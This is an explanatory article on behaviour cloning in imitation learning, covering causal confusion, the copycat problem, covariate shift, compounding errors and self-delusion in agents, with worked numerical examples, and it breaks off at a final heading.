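# How imitation-learned agents turn rare demonstrated actions into habits

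## What imitation learning copies, and what it can mistake for a reason

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a machine to act by giving it examples of a demonstrator acting. The demonstrator may be a person driving a car, a player at a keyboard, an operator moving a robot arm by remote control, or another program that already does the task well. Behaviour cloning is the simplest of these methods and one of the oldest. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Behaviour cloning trains the machine to predict what the demonstrator did, given the information the demonstrator had.

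Training a neural network to brake a car is a simple example of imitation learning. A camera films an hour of a person's driving at ten frames a second, and a sensor records whether the brake pedal is down at each frame. This gives 36,000 pairs of an input x (the image) and an action a (pedal down or up). The network takes each image and outputs a probability for each action. Its loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the driver's actual action, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 99 percent and about 4.6 for 1 percent. Training adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average of −log π(a | x) over all the pairs, where π is the policy, the rule that maps inputs to actions or to probabilities over actions. A recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), gives the same objective, with the recent history and the task added to the input. After training, the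 policy controls the brake from live images, without the driver.

That average doesn't include the driver's reason for braking. The agent can lower the average by using anything in the image that helps predict the pedal, even if the driver never looked at it.

Engineers usually test a cloned policy first on recordings kept out of training. The error they measure there is the offline error. The policy does not act during this test, so every image comes from the demonstrator's own drive. On the road the policy runs in closed loop, which means that its actions change what it receives next. If it brakes late, the next images show a bumper closer than any in the recording. This difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called covariate shift, and it makes a low offline error weaker evidence of good driving than it may seem. *Physical AI* makes the general point that low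 validation loss does not guarantee success at the task. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) write in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that practitioners have often found a dramatic gap between offline error and closed-loop performance when a policy receives previous actions as part of its input.

### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imagined cars, each driven by a neural network. One network receives a view of the road and the dashboard, where a small light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the network with the masked view drives well on the road. The other drives worse despite having more information, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

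The offline error can miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the driver brakes sixty times in the hour, for three seconds each time, and the light in each frame shows whether the pedal was down one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong on the first frame of each braking and the first frame after each release. That makes 120 frames out of 36,000, an error of a third of one percent, but those are the only frames at which the driver pressed or released the pedal. A car controlled by this rule never starts braking on its own, because the pedal stays up while the light is off, and the light stays off while the pedal is up. If something else presses the pedal once, the light comes on and the rule holds the pedal down for good. A real network would also use the rest of the image and fail less completely, but de Haan and colleagues did find the same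 reversal in simulated tasks, where adding a trace of the previous action to the input made control worse.

Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues also call it causal misidentification. A policy can infer the demonstrator's previous action from the dashboard light or from a few seconds of past video, and some policies receive that action directly as input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls it the copycat problem when the misleading cue is the previous action.

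### Finding the light on, and switching it on

De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Arrows run from what was in view a moment ago, and from what the driver's foot did then, to everything in the present image. The pedestrian who was on the crossing a tenth of a second ago is still there, and the lamp is lit because the pedal was down. Only some things in the present image have an arrow to the present action, and these include the pedestrian but not the lamp. The past therefore also affects the present action through the pedestrian, and the lamp and the present use of the pedal are correlated because both depend on the previous moment.

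*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing from doing. Seeing is written p(A | X), which is how often the driver takes action A when X happens to have a certain value. Doing is written p(A | do(X)), which is how often the driver would take A if someone set X to that value, so that X no longer depended on its usual causes.

In the invented hour of driving, p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) are very different. The driver is braking in 29 of every 30 frames with the lamp on, or 97 percent, and in about 0.2 percent of frames with it off. If a mechanic wired the lamp to a switch and flicked it at random, the driver would ignore it and brake about 5 percent of the time whether it was on or off, because that is how much of the hour they spend braking. Behaviour cloning fits p(A | X). De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy needs p(A | do(X))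 once its own actions start to alter its inputs, since any such shift in X amounts to someone setting X. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner which matches the demonstrator on p(A | do(X)) for every X must have the correct causal arrows into the action, which means it cannot be using the lamp.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to covariate shift driven by feedback, rather than to a problem about causes. A common cause does harm when it is unrecorded, but in these set-ups the previous input and the previous action are both recorded. The gap between 97 and 5 percent appears when the lamp is considered alone. It disappears when the pedestrian is considered too, because the driver brakes for a pedestrian whether the lamp happened to be lit or somebody lit it. Plain behaviour cloning would therefore learn the right rule, given unlimited data that cover every combination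 and a network able to represent the driver's rule. On their account, it fails because the data are finite or the network is too limited, and the learner comes to rely on features that predict actions very well in the recording but shift badly in use.

Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the car as described, but the practical difference is smaller than the dispute suggests, because the combination that would correct the network, a reason to brake with the lamp still dark, appears in only 60 of 36,000 frames. The disagreement does affect the remedy. De Haan and colleagues want experiments to find out which inputs matter, while Spencer and colleagues want to measure the shift and correct for it. Spencer and colleagues agree that if the driver had reacted to something no sensor picked up, such as a siren, the confounding would be real and no amount of recorded driving would remove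 it.

Spencer and colleagues note that controllers often need to depend on past actions, either for smooth movement or for hysteresis, where an agent acts differently in the same situation depending on what it was doing before. This dependence becomes a problem when the agent chooses its next action based on its previous one instead of the situation.

### Four kinds of demonstrated action

A driving policy can make the mistake of braking, which every driver needs to do, at the wrong time. Copying an action in the recordings that nobody needed to take is a different kind of mistake.

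When someone plays a game in which they walk through a building, a recording of their play shows walking forward often, and it is needed. Pressing the button that opens a door is also needed but rare. It may fill only a handful of frames in an hour, yet the player can't get past the first door without it. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, trained game agents partly on human recordings and found that the left mouse button made up less than 1 percent of the valid inputs, although they consider such actions critical for progress. A key that the player brushes by accident is rare too, but incidental. Both the accidental key press and the door button enter the loss in the same way, as an observation paired with an action to predict, and their frequency can't distinguish them because both are rare.

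Idle time in demonstrations is often incidental, but it is not always rare. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost robot arm. The demonstrations began with a pause before the operator moved, typically 2.8 seconds long, and these pauses made up 17.4 percent of all frames. Diffusion Policy, which produces a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one, failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the pauses from the demonstrations, the same recipe failed to start in 15 of 150. Most of the trimmed and untrimmed trials took place on different days, but an untrimmed control run alongside the trimmed policies also failed to start in 9 of 10 trials. These policies received camera images and joint positions but no list of past actions. The freeze sustained itself through those inputs, because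 an arm that has not moved gets nearly the same picture again, and in the demonstrations the operator stays still when the scene looks like that. Yet two other kinds of policy, ACT and π0.5, learned from the same untrimmed demonstrations and started every time, so idle frames alone do not cause the freeze.

Pauses in the middle of a task can have the same effect. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) observed in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* that demonstrators hesitate briefly before difficult movements and that policies trained on such data may stop there indefinitely. But some waiting is correct. In the recordings of the survival game Crafter described in *CrafterDojo* (2025), half of all actions are "do nothing". Nearly half of those occur during sleep, and some of the long waits have a purpose, as when the agent stands beside a stone that shields it from a skeleton's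 arrows.

### When the rare action disappears

A rare action can also vanish instead of growing into a habit, and for an action like the door button that is the more obvious worry. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) write the cloning loss as a sum over the different behaviours in the data, L = Σ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ is the share of the data that shows behaviour i and Dᵢ measures how far the policy departs from it. No term can be negative, so Dᵢ is at most L/ρᵢ. If the button press makes up 1 percent of the data, a total loss of 0.02 guarantees only that the policy's departure on the button is no greater than 2, which is a weak bound. This is the worst case, and a network with spare capacity may still learn the button well.

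Simulations by Parekh and colleagues support this. A robot arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table, with 21 demonstrations for each position. When they cut one position to 9 demonstrations and raised the others to 27, success at that position fell significantly, whichever position it was. But that position still made up about 14 percent of the demonstrations, far more than the 1 percent for a mouse button, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size for truly rare actions.

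An agent can even both lose and overuse the same action. If it follows the brake-light rule, it never starts braking on its own, but it keeps braking indefinitely once something else applies the brake.

### How often, how long, and when

Amplification means that an agent takes an action more often, or for longer, than demonstrators did in comparable situations. The situations must be comparable because an agent that gets lost in the building will meet more closed doors than the player did, so a higher count of button presses would not be evidence of a habit. Whether the agent acts in the right situations is a separate question, which can be measured by counting how many of its presses happen at a closed door and how many closed doors get a press.

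An invented example shows why one number is not enough. Each row describes an hour in which the player or agent comes to ten closed doors.

| | Presses | Length of each | Total time | Presses at a closed door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | 10 | 0.5 s | 5 s | 10 |
| Agent that presses too often | 40 | 0.5 s | 20 s | 10 |
| Agent that holds too long | 10 | 2 s | 20 s | 10 |
| Agent that presses in the wrong place | 10 | 0.5 s | 5 s | 1 |

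Someone who measured only the share of time the button is down would find the same fourfold excess in two agents with different faults, and would pass the agent that opens one door in ten. The faults can occur separately because they arise at different moments. How often an action occurs depends on what the policy does while the action is off, and how long it lasts depends on what the policy does while it is on. A policy that receives its own last action, or a trace of it, can get one of these right and the other badly wrong. Fit depends on whether the policy's behavior in either state changes with the situation.

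Cowling's frozen arm is a real example of a policy getting only the duration of an action wrong. The operator and the policy each began a trial with a single pause. Judging by the demonstrations, standing still was the correct action at the first frame. The operator's pause typically lasted 2.8 seconds, while the policy's lasted the full 30 seconds allowed.

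## Theory: how a rare action can sustain itself

Cowling's arm started its pause correctly but never ended it. A model with one key and two numbers illustrates how a policy can get into that state. The numbers don't come from any recording.

At each time step, the player presses the key with probability a (the onset rate) if it is up, and releases it with probability r (the release rate) if it is down. An average press lasts 1/r steps, and over a long recording the player holds the key for a/(a + r) of the time. With a = 0.001 and r = 0.2, the average press lasts 5 steps and the player holds the key about 0.5 percent of the time. At ten steps a second, that is a half-second press about every 100 seconds.

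High offline accuracy does not rule out failure in closed loop. On a recording of this player, the rule "repeat the last action" predicts 99.8 percent of steps correctly, because it is wrong only where a press begins or ends. In closed loop, it gets stuck just as the brake-light rule does. The rule "never press" predicts 99.5 percent of steps correctly but never opens a door.

A learner that matches both rates, and draws its actions at random with those probabilities, presses as often and as long as the player did. Receiving the previous action as input is therefore harmless in itself. But if the learner matches the onset rate and its release rate falls to 0.01, it holds the key 9.1 percent of the time, eighteen times the player's share, in presses that average 100 steps. This learner and the perfect one both score 99.8 percent on an accuracy test, because both give a higher probability to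 the key staying as it is than to it changing.

The training loss only weakly distinguishes the perfect learner from the one that holds too long. The average of −log π is 0.0104 for the first and 0.0125 for the second. A learner could also have the key down 9.1 percent of the time by pressing too often, with an onset rate of 0.02 and normal releases, but its loss would be 0.0265. Pressing too often therefore raises the loss between seven and eight times as much as holding too long. In this model at least, the difference arises because the action is rare. The recording has 200 steps with the key up for every step with it down, so a mistake about what to do while holding the key adds very little to the average loss.

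### Where hysteresis comes from

The player presses for a reason, so the model needs something to look at. Let x be the visual evidence for pressing, such as how clearly a closed door is in view. The policy computes a logit, the logarithm of the odds of pressing, which is above zero when pressing is the likelier action:

logit = b + w·(previous action) + s·x

The previous action is 1 if the key was down and 0 if it was up. The constant b sets how likely a press is without any evidence, w is the weight on the policy's previous action, and s is the weight on its observation.

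If the policy always takes the more likely action, it presses a key that is up when x rises above −b/s and releases a key that is down only when x falls below −(b + w)/s. Between those two values, a band of width w/s, the key stays where it was. With b = −6, w = 8 and s = 4, the policy presses the key when x rises above 1.5 and releases it when x falls below −0.5. At x = 1, it presses the key only if it was already pressing it. This is hysteresis, as in a thermostat with separate on and off temperatures.

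A large w can come from accurate learning rather than a training error. Fitting the formula, with x left out, to the player above, who holds the key for five steps at a time, gives b = −6.9 and w = 8.3.

The learner that matched both rates behaves well as long as it draws its actions at random from its learned probabilities. If an engineer makes it take the likelier action every time, it never starts a press, and it never lets go if it is already holding, because after each step of holding there is an 80 percent chance of holding on. A policy can thus get stuck even when its learned probabilities are correct, only because of how it turns them into actions.

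### What sampling temperature changes

A setting called temperature moves the policy between sampling from its learned probabilities and always taking the likelier action. The policy divides its logits by the temperature before it draws an action. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the likelier action more strongly. With the same weights as before and the evidence fixed at x = 0, which is inside the band, the key behaves as follows.

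| Temperature | Average press | One press every | Share of time down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 steps | 25 steps | 15% |
| 1 | 8.4 steps | 413 steps | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 56 steps | 163,000 steps | 0.03% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the total time by more than 98 percent but makes each press almost seven times as long, so someone who measured only the share would conclude that the habit was gone.

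Holding x at 0 also makes the low temperature look better than it is, because almost nothing starts a press there. In a real game x changes. If a door flashes past and x briefly jumps to 2, the policy presses the key, and after x returns to 0 the press lasts another 56 steps on average at the low temperature, compared with 8 at temperature 1. When x is above the middle of the band, which is 0.5 here, lowering the temperature raises the share of time the key is down. At x = 1, that share is 98 percent at temperature 1 and almost 100 percent at temperature 0.5.

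### Why the key stays down

A player usually releases the key because something has changed, such as the door opening, which lowers x. The policy can fail to respond to that change if training left s too small. With s = 1 and the other weights as before, the key goes on at x = 6 and off at x = −2. If the door opens during a press and x falls from 2 to −1, the policy keeps holding the key, whereas it would have released it under the old weights.

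Training can easily leave s too small, because the previous action alone predicts 99.8 percent of the recorded steps. The evidence lowers the loss mainly at the few frames where the player changes action. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) treats the copycat problem as a case of shortcut learning, in which neural networks tend to learn an easy solution instead of the intended one. It links the shortcut to scenes and actions that change smoothly, where extrapolating from the recent past nearly always works.

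Sometimes the inputs don't contain the cue for stopping. Cowling's operator presumably started moving when they felt ready, which the camera images don't show. At best, a policy can then learn an average release rate. This works if the policy samples its actions, but fails if it always takes the likelier one.

Holding the key can also take the agent into situations that are not in the recording. Only about one in 800 of the player's presses lasts longer than 30 steps, and an hour of play at ten steps a second contains about 36 presses, so the hour almost certainly has no example of what the player does after 30 steps of holding. If holding the key changes the view, for example by turning the camera to the wall, the training loss never constrained the policy's release rate there. The two faults make each other worse, since a policy that misses the cue for stopping is more likely to hold the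 key past 30 steps.

### How mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a general limit on the damage that such feedback can do. Suppose a run has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost when the learner acts and J(π*) for the demonstrator's. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations drawn from the demonstrator's own runs, then

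J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The learner has T chances to leave the demonstrator's path, each with probability at most ε. Once it has left, the assumption doesn't limit its errors, so it may make a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these gives a bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes. In ordinary prediction, where a mistake has no effect on the next input, the bound would be Tε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the first bound is 1,000 mistakes and the second is one.

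The ε in this bound is the offline error, measured in the demonstrator's situations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the theorem in this form. Spencer and colleagues restate it with the error measured in the learner's own situations, which seems to be a slip.

The bound is tight, meaning that some problems really are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite one from Kääriäinen (2006) that is very close to the copycat problem. A learner predicts the next item of a sequence and receives the previous item as its input. In training that item is always correct, and in use it is the learner's own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes in T steps is

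T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

The rule that repeats the last action has an error rate of ε = 0.002, for which the formula gives 8.9 mistakes in a run of 100 steps and 378 in a run of 1,000. On recorded sequences of the same lengths, the same learner would make 0.2 and 2 mistakes. The formula applies to a yes-or-no sequence in which one slip makes every later prediction wrong until another slip cancels it.

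The harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone could recover from it. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. The demonstrator can let go of a stray key within a few steps, so u is small. If the key made the player jump off a ledge, u could be nearly as large as T, and the improved bound would be no better than the old one. Methods such as DAgger try to reduce ε by having the demonstrator label the situations that the learner reaches.

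Newer theory has found worst cases both worse and better than T²ε. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe work on continuous control, such as steering or setting a robot's joint angles, where the closed-loop error can grow exponentially with the length of the run even though the demonstrator recovers well from disturbances. For discrete choices, they cite work by Foster and others in which changing the loss alone can remove any adverse effect of length. A key press is a discrete choice, so T²ε describes how much error could build up but doesn't predict that it will. The camera that the key turns may still be a continuous system.

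### Three regimes of covariate shift

According to Spencer and colleagues, whether behaviour cloning has this problem depends on whether the learner's class of policies contains the demonstrator's rule, and on whether the demonstrator visited the situations the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, the class contains the rule, so enough data can push ε, and with it T²ε, to zero. In the hard regime, the class doesn't contain the rule, so some error always remains and the learner gets into situations that the demonstrator never visited. The quadratic growth is then unavoidable unless the learner can go back to the demonstrator.

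Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these two Goldilocks. Its error also never goes away, but the demonstrator visits every situation at least occasionally, so no situation is more than C times as common for the learner as for the demonstrator. They prove that the extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, C = 18 and u = 1, these are 18 and 1,000.

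The model key can fall on either side of that line, depending largely on how holding it changes the view. The learner with the slow release holds the key eighteen times as much as the player, so C is about 18 if only the position of the key matters. If the view also changes as the press goes on, C is roughly 11,000, because the learner spends 6.7 percent of its time beyond the thirtieth step of a press and the player spends only about six steps in a million there. If the player always lets go before the thirtieth step, no finite C exists and the problem is in the hard regime.

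Spencer and colleagues also construct a small problem in which one correct action always repairs a mistake. Behaviour cloning's total error can still grow with T² in this problem, because the demonstrator never made the mistake and so the recordings don't contain the repair. By the same reasoning, an agent with a stuck key may be one step from normal behaviour but have no example of that step.

### Covariate shift or causal confusion?

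These derivations support Spencer and colleagues' objection to the causal account of the brake light. The failures above can be derived from feedback and from errors concentrated in rare situations, without reference to causes.

Spencer and colleagues also have some experimental support. They trained cloned policies on standard simulated control tasks with and without the previous action in the input, using 25 demonstrations per task. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the average score was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against −99.6 for the demonstrator. De Haan and colleagues had found that the same addition hurt performance in MountainCar. Spencer and colleagues report that when they repeated experiments in which others had seen cloning do badly, stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results. In Walker2d,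 a simulated two-legged robot, the average score fell from 5,349 without the previous action to 4,451 with it, but the scores with it varied by more than that.

So better training can eliminate the problem, at least in tasks of this size. Spencer and colleagues themselves say these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding that engineers see on real machines, which limits how far the result generalizes.

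In an appendix, de Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each input in MountainCar carries about the demonstrator's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the added previous action carried 0.654, so simple correlation can't separate them. The usual next step is to measure how much each input adds once the previous state and action are known. The real causes then added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the previous action added 0.027. That last figure should be zero, because the previous action is already known, so it is presumably estimation error, and the figures for the real causes are even smaller. Someone applying a standard method for finding causes in recorded data would therefore conclude that nothing the demonstrator saw influenced its actions.

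This happens because the car's position and speed follow exactly from its position, speed and action one step earlier, so no recording shows the past and present varying separately. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to experiment.

Spencer and colleagues' argument that unlimited data would cure the problem depends mostly on the condition that the data cover every combination. In an environment as predictable as MountainCar, a demonstrator who never makes a mistake doesn't produce the missing combinations, however long the recording runs. "Missing coverage" and "missing causal structure" seem to describe the same gap in the data.

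The accounts do differ when something that influenced the demonstrator is missing from the record. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, study disturbances in the demonstrator's actions that last for several steps. For example, a drone's joystick might stick to the left for half a second. The recorded actions point left, and the drone has already drifted left because of the earlier part of the same fault, so the learner finds that being on the left predicts steering left. Spencer and colleagues accept this kind of confounding as real. Choudhury and Bagnell, who both worked on the 2022 paper, had also signed the objection to de Haan and colleagues. They seem to have objected to causal tools only where every variable was recorded.

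*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the two problems in the same way. It uses "causal confusion" only for misleading recorded inputs whose causal role is unknown, and treats hidden influences separately. One of its experiments suggests that a hidden influence and covariate shift cause harm in combination. In a simulated recommendation task with 100 demonstrations, imitation reached the optimal score when there was no shift between the demonstrations and use, and the score fell as the shift grew.

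### Where the two views recommend different remedies

For the learner with the slow release, De Haan and colleagues would train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They would then test the subsets, either by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the policies disagree. An input that fails the test would have no influence on the action.

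Withholding the previous action from the learner is clearly right for the brake light, but it could be a mistake for the model key. If the player holds the key partly because they are already holding it, the previous action belongs in the rule. A learner with neither the previous action nor any other evidence can only press at random in 0.5 percent of steps. It holds the key for the correct total time, but it presses five times as often as the player and each press lasts about one step, which would be too short to open a door that needs the key held for half a second.

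Spencer and colleagues keep the input and change how much each recorded frame counts. Their ALICE methods (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) run the learner in a simulator to see which situations it reaches. The simplest version weights each recorded frame in proportion to how much more common its situation is for the learner than for the demonstrator. Frames with the key down would count eighteen times as much, which raises the penalty for the slow release from 0.002 to 0.039. Reweighting changes the learner, which in turn changes the weights, so the procedure repeats until both settle. It needs no new demonstrations, but it has no recorded frames to reweight in situations the demonstrator never reached, such as the thirty-first step of a press if the player always let go sooner.

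One result from de Haan and colleagues fits this view better than it fits theirs. They also trained policies with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which lets the learner act during training and trains it to make its runs resemble the demonstrator's. GAIL does not identify which inputs are causes, yet its training curves with and without the misleading input did not differ significantly. Practice in the learner's own situations was apparently enough, although it took about 1,500 episodes in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where their own method needed tens of episodes.

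Reweighting doesn't help with a hidden influence such as the sticking joystick, because the recorded actions themselves are misleading. For this case, Swamy and colleagues use instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics. They look for something that moves the drone but is unrelated to the current disturbance, and train the agent only on the part of the movement that it explains. One of their two algorithms uses only recorded data.

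Researchers also disagree about whether recorded data can ever be enough. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* assumes the misleading input is known in advance to be the previous action, and removes its influence without letting the learner act. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) argue that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent compounding errors and the repetition that comes with them. They therefore suggest that the success of such offline methods in simulation may not carry over to real problems.

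Their claim concerns learners that lack information the demonstrator had, and it probably shouldn't be applied much more widely. In continuous control where the learner sees the full state, Zhang and colleagues prove that it can keep its errors from growing exponentially without repeated access to the demonstrator. If the system settles down by itself after a disturbance, the policy only needs to commit to several actions at a time. Otherwise, someone has to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording, so that the data include small mistakes and how to recover from them.

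## Theory: when an agent treats its own action as evidence

The failures in the previous section came from a learner that fitted the recordings badly or turned good probabilities into actions badly. A learner can also get stuck when all its probabilities are right and it samples its actions from them. This happens when the demonstrators knew something the learner can't observe. Their actions are then evidence about the hidden fact, and the learner has to use that evidence to predict their next action well. When it later acts for itself, it still treats its own past actions as evidence, although it chose them without knowing the fact. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion.

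### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement opens the box with the prize. A model is trained on many such rounds, with data that include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but never the arrangement itself. The model predicts the expert as well as possible from this data, giving each box a probability of one half and then, once the expert has opened one, predicting a prize with certainty.

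If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, because it still gives each a probability of one half. Suppose it opens box 1. In the recordings, box 1 always held the prize when someone opened it, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is one half.

Bayes' rule shows where the error comes in. Write θ for the hidden arrangement, a for the action and o for what the agent observes afterwards. The model updates its probability for θ like this:

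P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is how likely the expert was to take action a under arrangement θ. It is good evidence if the expert acted. If the model acted, it is no evidence at all, because the model's choice didn't depend on θ. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the agent's own action as an intervention, do(a), which removes that factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

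The agent still learns from the effects of its action, but no longer from the fact that it took it.

This correction requires knowing what caused what. If someone filled the boxes after the agent chose, the choice could be evidence about the contents, and dropping the factor would be a mistake.

### A habitual presser

The same error can turn a rare key press into a habit. In an invented example, 1 percent of demonstrators press a key on 90 percent of steps, and the rest press it on 0.1 percent. Each demonstrator's presses are independent from step to step, and nothing on the screen shows which kind of demonstrator is playing.

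The chance of a press at the first step is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 1.0 percent. Habitual pressers account for nine tenths of that, so after one press the model assigns a 90 percent probability to imitating a habitual presser. The chance of another press is then 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.001, or 81 percent. If the press is treated as an intervention, the probability of imitating a habitual presser stays at 1 percent, and the chance of another press stays at 1.0 percent.

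In the previous section's two-state model, the player's next action actually depended on the last one. Here the dependence arises only because the agent is uncertain about whom it is imitating.

The habit doesn't change the average number of presses. If the first step passes without a press, the chance of a press at the second step falls to 0.19 percent. The overall chance at the second step is therefore 1.0% × 81% + 99.0% × 0.19%, which is again 1.0 percent. It stays at 1.0 percent at every later step, because an agent that samples from the correct conditional probabilities reproduces the demonstrators' sequences as often as they occurred. Over 100 steps, the demonstrators and the agent both average one press per episode. An agent that treats its presses as interventions also averages one, but about 63 percent of its episodes contain a press, compared with 10 percent of the demonstrators'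 episodes.

The agent presses the key as often and as persistently as the population it learned from, so the habit isn't obviously a fault. It becomes one if the habitual pressers had a reason that the agent couldn't observe, because the agent then acts in the wrong situations. Suppose the key works a pump, and 1 percent of the recordings come from boats with a leak that the player knew about but the camera missed. In 10,000 runs, 100 of them in leaking boats, the agent pumps constantly in about 100 runs. About 99 of those are in dry boats, and about 99 leaking boats go without a pump.

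The overall frequency rises only with some further error, and persistence makes the agent very sensitive to such errors. If the network assigns a press a probability of 2.0 percent instead of 1.0 percent at the first step only, the agent makes 81 percent more presses over 100 steps, because most of the extra presses start a habit. With the same error, the agent that treats its presses as interventions makes 1 percent more presses.

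### Why feedback may not correct it

The agent could check for a leak by looking at the floor of the boat. Suppose a dry floor is four times as likely in a sound boat as in a leaking one. Seeing a dry floor then divides the odds of a leak by four. But if the agent treats its own presses as the demonstrator's, each press multiplies those odds by 900. When the agent presses habitually, its presses and pauses together multiply the odds by an average of about 360 per step, so seeing a dry floor never offsets the increase.

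In a leaking boat, the same error works in the other direction, because the agent treats not pressing as evidence that there is no leak. Each step without a press divides the odds of a leak by ten, while seeing a wet floor multiplies them by only four, so the odds fall even when the floor is wet. An agent that treated its actions as interventions would consider a leak more likely than not after seeing a wet floor only four times.

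Ortega and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best, pulls it on 60 percent of rounds, and pulls each of the others on 10 percent. The paper shows three 20-round runs in which the agent treated its own past pulls as evidence, and three in which it treated them as interventions. When it treated them as evidence, it pulled one wrong arm 19 times in one run, although that arm paid out only five times. It mostly pulled a different wrong arm in a second run, and found the best arm in the third. Over the last five rounds of each of these runs, it pulled the best arm 5 times out of 15, compared with 14 out of 15 when it treated its pulls as interventions.

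Six runs is a small sample, but the expected result can be calculated. Once the agent has settled on a wrong arm, its own pulls add about 0.90 per round to the log odds of that arm over the best one, while the payouts subtract only about 0.38. To outweigh the pulls, the payouts would have to favor the best arm about 86 percent of the time instead of 75 percent.

In their work on unobserved contexts, Swamy and colleagues varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback in the same problem, running each setting for 2,000 steps. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The agent that treated them as evidence matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first random choice throughout and was right in one run out of five. A small change in the error rate or the feedback's reliability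 could make it fail where it had succeeded.

The agent succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes. A careless expert's pull is weaker evidence of which arm is best, so the agent's own pulls mislead it less. By the same calculation, an expert who picks the best arm 96 percent of the time leaves the agent stuck unless the feedback is right about 99 percent of the time. Cleaning stray actions out of the data to prevent habits could therefore backfire by making the remaining actions stronger evidence.

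Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion has little effect when the observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. A camera that showed the leak itself would remove the problem on the boat.

### Counterfactual teaching

Someone who knows the possible hidden facts, and how the expert acts under each, can calculate the corrected probabilities directly. But a network trained to predict sequences doesn't provide P(a | θ) as a separate number that an engineer could remove, so Ortega and colleagues change the training instead.

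Each episode has a randomly drawn hidden fact that the expert sees but the agent doesn't. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to every action, samples one and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the usual cloning loss applies to the probability the agent gave that action. The episode continues from the agent's action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the agent learns from the action the expert would have taken instead of the one it took.

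In these episodes, the agent chose its past actions without seeing the hidden fact, so those actions give no information about it beyond what the observations gave. A network that learns to predict the expert well will therefore not use them as evidence about that fact.

DAgger collects almost the same data, but it is designed to address covariate shift, and its advantage over ordinary cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator. Ortega and colleagues argue that when the demonstrator knows a fact hidden from the learner, ordinary cloning remains biased no matter how large the network and dataset are.

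Recordings can't replace the expert here. If the recorded expert pulled arm 1 first and the agent pulls arm 3, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with arm 3 may come from an episode in which a different arm was best, so the trainer can't combine the two recordings. More data doesn't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that needs assumptions about the hidden fact. Bareinboim and colleagues give a condition on the causal diagram for when behaviour cloning can match the expert.

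### When more history helps

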